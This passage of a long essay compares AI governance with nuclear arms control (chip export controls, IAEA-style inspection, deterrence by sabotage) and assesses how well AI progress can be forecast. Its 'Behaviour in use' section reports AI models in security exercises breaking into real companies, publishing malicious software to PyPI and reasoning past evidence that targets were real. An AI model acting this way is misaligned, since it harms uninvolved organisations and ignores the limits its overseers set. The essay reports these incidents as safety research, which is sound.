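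Amodei is more careful in his essay than in his remark, and even he does not want to treat AI as a nuclear material for every purpose. For domestic regulation, he thinks AI is currently best compared to cars, aircraft and drugs, though the most powerful systems may later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". In foreign policy, he already considers AI "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". These positions are consistent, since governments often let their own citizens use things that they would not sell to an enemy.

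### Chips compared with enriched uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI through chips. Computing power can be measured, and inspectors can detect it in large amounts. Sellers can refuse to supply the chips, which only a few companies produce. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them. The paper also warns that controls on computing power could invade privacy and concentrate power.

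Enriched uranium is scarce because enrichment is difficult, although the ore is fairly common. Advanced chips are scarce for a similar reason. They contain billions of tiny transistors and depend on special memory that is itself in short supply. But the amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the amount of computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would in three years take

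10,000 × 2^(−36/8) ≈ 440

Controls on chips therefore cannot keep a rival below a fixed level of ability for long, though they can keep it behind the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving.

Advanced chips have fewer suppliers than enriched uranium, which should make them easier to control. More than a dozen countries can enrich uranium, while the most advanced chips come mainly from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts this but calls the two companies' dominance temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up.

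Smuggling chips is much easier than hiding a data centre. Chips emit no radiation and look like other electronics. On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. By comparison, the IAEA tries to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

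A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. This problem doesn't arise with uranium, because nobody can build a bomb from uranium that stays abroad. In November 2026 the American export control bureau issued a rule to close the gap (BIS, 2026), which requires data centres to have a licence if they use the restricted chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Renting does give the controlling country one advantage, because a data centre can cut off a customer, which a uranium supplier cannot do after delivery.

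Huang is right that China has substitutes, but he is probably wrong about how good they are. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of the capacity, so China would need about 14 such sites to match the American one. Epoch AI agrees with Huang that China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and spare electricity does not help without chips to use it. Still, comparing two sites gives only a rough idea of the gap between the two countries.

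Huawei's chips are good enough for some work. TechNode (2026), in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses the Ascend 950 to serve a substantial share of live traffic for one of its models. The report concerns running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one at the frontier.

China's government has complicated both men's arguments. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Beijing wants independence from American technology enough to hold up these chips, selling it more is unlikely to keep it dependent in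 the way Huang hopes. The holdup also suggests that China values the chips less than Amodei's comparison implies, since a state seeking nuclear weapons would be very unlikely to delay their delivery.

Having a substitute does not by itself set chips apart from uranium. Pakistan could not buy what it needed for a bomb, so it built its own enrichment plant with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Nuclear export controls delayed countries and raised their costs, but stopped only some of them.

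Nuclear materials resemble AI in their civilian uses more closely than people often assume. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel at 4% uranium-235 has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 175. Reaching 90%, for a bomb, means removing only about 167 more, so most of the enrichment is already done by the time uranium is reactor fuel. But an inspector can measure the percentage, and 4% uranium cannot explode. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for an AI chip, because the same H200 can help design a drug in the morning and search for software flaws in the afternoon without any physical change.

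The biggest difference is that controlling uranium limits the number of bombs, while controlling chips does not limit how many copies people can make of a model once it has been trained. Controlling chips does limit how many copies can run at the same time, which is why Patel's distinction between a thousand hackers and a million matters.

Chips therefore resemble uranium most in how they are made and least in what happens afterwards. That supports export controls as a way to gain time. AI Frontiers, despite its title, accepts that controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and says the real question is how to use it. When Patel spoke of "these few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant, and the dispute depends largely on the answer. If AI's most dangerous abilities arrive by 2028, a delay of two years could matter a great deal. If they take twenty years, Huang's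 worry about building up a Chinese chip industry looks much stronger.

### What the IAEA does

The IAEA has promoted and inspected civilian nuclear technology since 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations. They count and weigh fuel, take samples, and install cameras and seals. For each site they work out a balance:

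M = B + I − O − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, I is what came in, O is what went out, and E is the stock at the end. M is the "material unaccounted for", which is rarely zero because no measurement is perfect. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so inspectors at plants like this also have to rely on the cameras and seals.

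The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot close a site or punish anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a secret bomb programme elsewhere. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA developed an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later.

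### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed "something like an IAEA" in *Governance of superintelligence*. The body would cover only projects above a certain level of ability or computing power, so ordinary companies and researchers could ignore it. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how they release their models. The inspections and audits resemble the IAEA's work, but the power to restrict releases goes well beyond it and is closer to a national regulator's authority over a nuclear plant.

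Speaking to the Security Council that July, António Guterres called for a more vaguely defined UN body, which would spread AI's benefits, reduce its risks and administer whatever monitoring its members agreed on. He named the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation and the UN's climate science panel as possible models, though the climate panel does not carry out inspections. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, an arrangement much closer to the climate panel than to the IAEA.

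Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested dividing the work among three institutions. A joint research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would do frontier research, a body like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects, and a third would decide how to use the results. AI Frontiers notes that he brought up the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer.

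AI Frontiers argues that all such proposals start from the wrong model. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Trained models are software, and companies want to spread them widely to make money. It also points out that even one old atom bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI increases gradually. An inspector who keeps a country from getting its first bomb has achieved something definite, but there is no equivalent first AI model to block. AI Frontiers favors relying on bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

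Its objection to counting software is correct, but an inspector could count the machines instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how. During training, each chip would occasionally save a record of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check whether the saved weights fit the run the developer had declared.

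They would not have to check many. If a country secretly uses 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, the probability that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With a sample of 60 chips, this is about 95%, whether the country has declared ten thousand chips or a million. However, the sample includes only declared chips. A million smuggled chips would be like Iraq's secret sites, and no amount of sampling at the declared data centres would find them.

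Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that governments could reduce the difficulties of verifying an AI treaty to a level nuclear arms control has managed before, but only if they prepare. They would need ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and they would need to set up a partial inspection system early and fill its gaps once they had the political will. Nuclear history gives some support for starting with a partial system. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that satellites could see and did not count warheads.

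None of this would do much about models that already exist or dangerous models that need only a few hundred chips. An agency of this kind could plausibly monitor the most advanced models, as Altman's proposal asks. Restricting releases would be harder, because governments would have to give the agency a power that the IAEA does not have.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear technology was made before the IAEA existed, and it failed. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, with Oppenheimer as the most influential scientist among them, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. They thought inspections alone would not work, because building peaceful plants takes a country so far towards a bomb.

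The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in operation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons before discussing controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In July the United States tested two atom bombs at Bikini Atoll while the talks continued. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

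Stalin had reasons to refuse that had little to do with the plan's details. He was already building a bomb. The plan would have required him to open Soviet mines and factories to an authority with a Western majority while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. If the system had later collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build the weapon. Better drafting probably would not have overcome these objections.

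Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the plan for lessons about AI. They find it encouraging that governments seriously considered such a radical scheme. They also found that some of its American supporters sincerely wanted international control, while others mainly wanted the Soviet Union to be blamed for refusing it. Secrecy was another problem, because few people knew enough about the bomb to discuss its control.

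The order of concessions would be a problem with AI too. Amodei's coalition of democracies would share chips among its members, deny them to outsiders, and gradually admit countries that meet its standards. China could see this as much like Baruch's offer, since the leading country would keep its advantage while the other proved that it could be trusted. But China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946. It already has capable models and a chip industry, and the United States has no monopoly to protect. The two sides might at least conceivably agree to admit inspectors on the same day.

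### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If states cannot agree on controls, they might restrain each other by threats. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which fear of sabotage would keep each state from trying for a decisive lead. A threatened state could start by spying, then use secret cyberattacks to spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres are large and easy to damage. They hope the threat will keep the peace, but Katzke and Futerman described the same threat of attack as a reason why racing is dangerous.

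Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. This problem is much worse for AI than for nuclear missiles. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after an attack destroys its cities, so its leaders can wait when a warning might be false. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov waited when a satellite system wrongly reported American missiles. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that waits too long may face a superintelligence that it can no longer sabotage, so it has to act on doubtful evidence.

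Suppose a government reviews its intelligence every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that its rival is about to win. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%

The 2% is invented, but even a small monthly error adds up. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow some inspections. Good inspections would make their scheme much safer, but deterrence would then depend on the same access to data centres that an agency would need, and states would have to negotiate that access first.

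### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about inspections. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

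Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

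An unwritten promise about military decisions is very hard to check. The incident channel is more modest but may be more useful, because each side can see whether the other answers. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up through a short written memorandum in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They first agreed to limit their missiles nine years later.

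## What AI developers can and cannot predict

Buffett's argument also depends on the claim that AI's makers "don't know where it's going". This is much truer at some of the five levels of foresight than at others, so each level needs its own evidence.

### Basic performance

A large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers want some idea of the result before they pay for it. They train a series of much smaller models, measure the error of each one and extend the trend. The best-known formula for doing this comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the error as

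L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average error per token at the end of training, where the error for each token is the same −log p that the training program computes. N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that no model can remove, because several words could often come next and nobody can know which one the writer chose. A/N^a is the extra error due to the model's limited size, so it shrinks as N grows. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that B/D^b is the error due to learning from a finite amount of text.

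The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and looked for the five constants that best matched the errors they measured. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Take Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021 with 280 billion parameters, which learned from 300 billion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

Most of the removable error comes from having too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so for a similar cost DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

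L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The team built this model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on almost every test they tried.

OpenAI made a bolder forecast with GPT-4. According to the company's technical report of 2023, its researchers fitted a simpler curve,

L = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and b is negative, so that the error falls towards the floor c as C grows. They fitted it to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the big run began, and without looking at its early results, they predicted its final error on a body of computer code that they had kept out of the training text. The prediction was very close.

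Developers have also made serious mistakes with such formulas. An earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, led companies to build models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to the small training runs behind that law, which the researchers measured before the models had finished learning. The Chinchilla constants had problems too. When Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, they got an irreducible error E of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two versions' predictions differ by only about 0.04, because the other terms offset most of the gap. For a vastly larger model, where those terms are close to zero, the predictions would differ by 0.13.

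This is probably part of why the formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew as the gap in computing power widened. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is consistent with this, because the company fitted its curve to a single, unchanging training recipe. OpenAI also chose to publish that one success, and we don't know how many forecasts failed. Still, a developer who measures carefully and changes little can predict a model's training error well, often before spending most of the money.

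### Abilities

Training error is a poor predictor of what a model can do, which is what users care about. Chinchilla's error of 1.94 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14.4%, compared with 13.6% for Gopher. Nobody could have predicted from these two figures that Chinchilla would score 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gopher 60%.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost every sum with three-digit numbers wrong, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

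Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 90% |

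A model can improve steadily while its scores stay almost flat and then jump, if the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When the team used scoring that did, the curves for arithmetic became much smoother.

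This explains many of the jumps but not all of them. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of the later research, concludes that choosing the scoring carefully removes only some of the irregularity. On certain tasks, a model's scores stay at the level of guessing until its training error falls below a threshold. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that small models give forecasters very little to measure on these tasks.

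The reply is also of limited use for predicting dangerous abilities. An attack on a computer network usually fails if one necessary step fails, so the all-or-nothing score matters most. A forecaster could still measure the success rate on single steps and use it to calculate the success rate of whole attacks, but small errors grow quickly. If an attack takes 50 steps, a forecaster who puts a model's success rate per step at 97% when it is actually 95% will predict that about 22% of its attacks succeed, when the true figure is about 8%.

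In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used existing data to examine how well training error predicts a model's scores on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, a straight line closely fitted the relationship in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from the same university that does much better. It uses a small neural network, trained on the histories of openly available models, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones, instead of looking for one formula that fits every task. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked for types of model that were absent from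 its training data.

An average error of two points is impressive, but it applies to a fairly easy version of the problem. The method extrapolates from earlier scores, so it only works for existing tests that already have some results. Its 66 tasks also come from open models, while the most worrying abilities appear first in private ones.

Much of what a finished model can do also depends on the later stages of training. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), these stages can greatly change a model's scores without changing the computing power used in the main run, so models trained with similar computing power can differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4 report describes how the company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test. But the report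 also shows that GPT-4 did very well on a task about judging whether a past bet had been wise, even though earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

Developers can therefore predict that the next model will be better at most of what they already test, and often roughly how much better. They are much less able to predict an ability nobody has thought to test, or when a weak ability will become useful. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws and Astra's success against Zero Energy were both surprises.

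### Behaviour in use

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security tests for similar cases. It found three and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from the previous January, in transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic published a longer analysis in September.

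All four incidents began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its intended target, found the real company on the internet and broke into its systems in four runs. It got passwords and a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

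Claude Mythos 5 took more steps. It found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install software that did not exist on PyPI, the public site from which most people install software written in the Python language. It set out to publish a malicious program there under the missing name. This required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. After failing to get money for the number, Mythos 5 found an email service that did not require one and uploaded the program. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the passwords it obtained there to get into that company's database.

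In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The machines were connected to the internet by mistake, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other. The models' instructions wrongly described the machines as offline and did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic says none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, and in July it blamed them mainly on these operational mistakes. It thought the models had attacked real systems because the models believed they were in a simulation.

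Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident after editing the evidence about whether the internet was real. Stronger signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the evidence without the rest of the context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

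Anthropic now describes two faults in the models' conduct: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm to finish a task. Neither was completely new to the company. Claude Fable 5, for example, had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

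Developers can misjudge the effects of a training choice even when they can compare the resulting models, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It made two versions of the model and trained only one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Tests of that version's conduct showed only a small decline, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that this was a mistake.

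Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a simulation and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or faking an identity, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The real risk is probably lower than these figures, because another AI program was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models sometimes concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, and the safeguards on its public models would have blocked much of it. But Anthropic does not know how often the conditions that provoke this conduct occur outside a test.

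An accidental internet connection also does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the test where the model took unauthorised actions.

### Looking inside the models

Dario Amodei had warned of this kind of surprise in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that "they are right to be concerned". When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. He argued that developers therefore "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviours they did not intend, and have trouble ruling them out.

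He called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is an overstatement, because doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone explained how it works. But aspirin does roughly the same thing in every patient, whereas people use the same AI model for thousands of different tasks.

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model. Individual parts of a neural network usually respond to several unrelated ideas, and for some time researchers could not separate them. They then found a mathematical method for doing so, which yields "features", patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Anthropic identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might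 contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the team had found at most about 3% of them.

Researchers can also trace how features work together. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. The most useful tool for prediction would be a check before release that reveals tendencies to lie or to seek power, which Amodei compares to a brain scan. Anthropic aimed for such methods to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

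The incidents of 2026 show that interpretability still had a long way to go. When Anthropic used it to examine whether Mythos 5 really believed the internet was a simulation, the results only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Interpretability methods helped somewhat to explain the conduct months later, but they had not predicted it. Amodei had been right about the cause of this problem, and the conduct of Mythos 5, his own company's model, is one of the best examples of it.

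### The dates of advances

Outside forecasters have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it has. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for professional forecasters to predict AI test scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to get 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The best model got about 50%. On the MMLU exam they expected 57.1%, but the best score was 67.5%, from DeepMind's Chinchilla. DeepMind could estimate that model's training error with a short formula, but the forecasters' prediction for the exam was about ten points too low.

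The following year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a much larger tournament with 169 participants. They were experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the 38 results known so far. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%.

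The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to be removing 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that continued the existing trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Those who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term dangers, so asking the most accurate forecasters is unlikely to settle arguments about AI risk.

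The institute's later surveys show the same tendency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2025 the typical expert surveyed gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. This does not prove the 60% estimate wrong, but probably few people who gave it expected a solution within about a year.

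METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the longest programming task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In a survey in April and May 2026, experts predicted that the best figure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

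Scores on a new test can rise even faster. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments in which a player has to work out the rules. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored below 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Designers usually build a new test from tasks that current models fail, so the first scores are close to zero and give forecasters almost no trend to extend.

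Some forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. The group's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed, which the group raised to about 75% with more data. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it was 74.5%. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when the true figure was about $20 billion.

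Heads of AI companies have also tended to predict progress too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. It counts only one success among five settled predictions, but it deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored a broader range of forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. If a leader promised something in six months, it usually took six to eighteen months.

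The AI Futures Project has also kept an unusually good record of how its views have changed. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the year by which two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that surpasses top human experts at almost every task.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
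|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | 2035 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that AI programmers had improved faster than expected. The group's forecasts changed little in August.

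In November, all the members who wrote the group's next update concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of this size by November a chance of under 4%. The estimate is very uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed.

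Kokotajlo's date moved back by more than three years during 2025. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, and few forecasters publish their old dates so openly, but a method that produces such changes cannot reliably predict a particular year. In the spring 2026 survey, the typical expert thought AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all their desk work would arrive around 2050, if it arrived this century. That is more than twenty years after Kokotajlo's date. The definitions differ somewhat, and the survey came before the autumn's results, but this does not explain so large a gap.

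### Effects on society

Economists have made precise forecasts of what AI will do to productivity, the amount that people produce in an hour of work. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the ten years after businesses widely adopted it. A year later Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated a total gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about twenty, though Acemoglu used a narrower measure of productivity.

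We cannot tell from 2026 data who was right. In the third quarter, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the country's long-run average and at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so AI had not yet produced a productivity boom. But only about a quarter of American businesses were using AI by the end of the year, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune, so Goldman's ten years may hardly have begun. Nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. AI has already had a large effect if growth would otherwise have been 1%, but almost none if it would have been 2%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) have since collected new forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which will eventually allow a fuller comparison.

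AI experts can be right that the technology will improve and still be wrong about its effect on a particular job, because that effect also depends on things outside their field. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading expert on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their job, and AI's effect on employment also depends on who is legally responsible for a diagnosis and on whether cheaper scans lead doctors to order more of them.

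Experts' views of AI's larger effects vary widely. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 30% chance that it would matter less than electricity, 35% that it would matter about as much, 24% that it would be more like the invention of agriculture, and 11% that it would compare with the rise of humans. They were also divided over whether the effects would be good, with about 58% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

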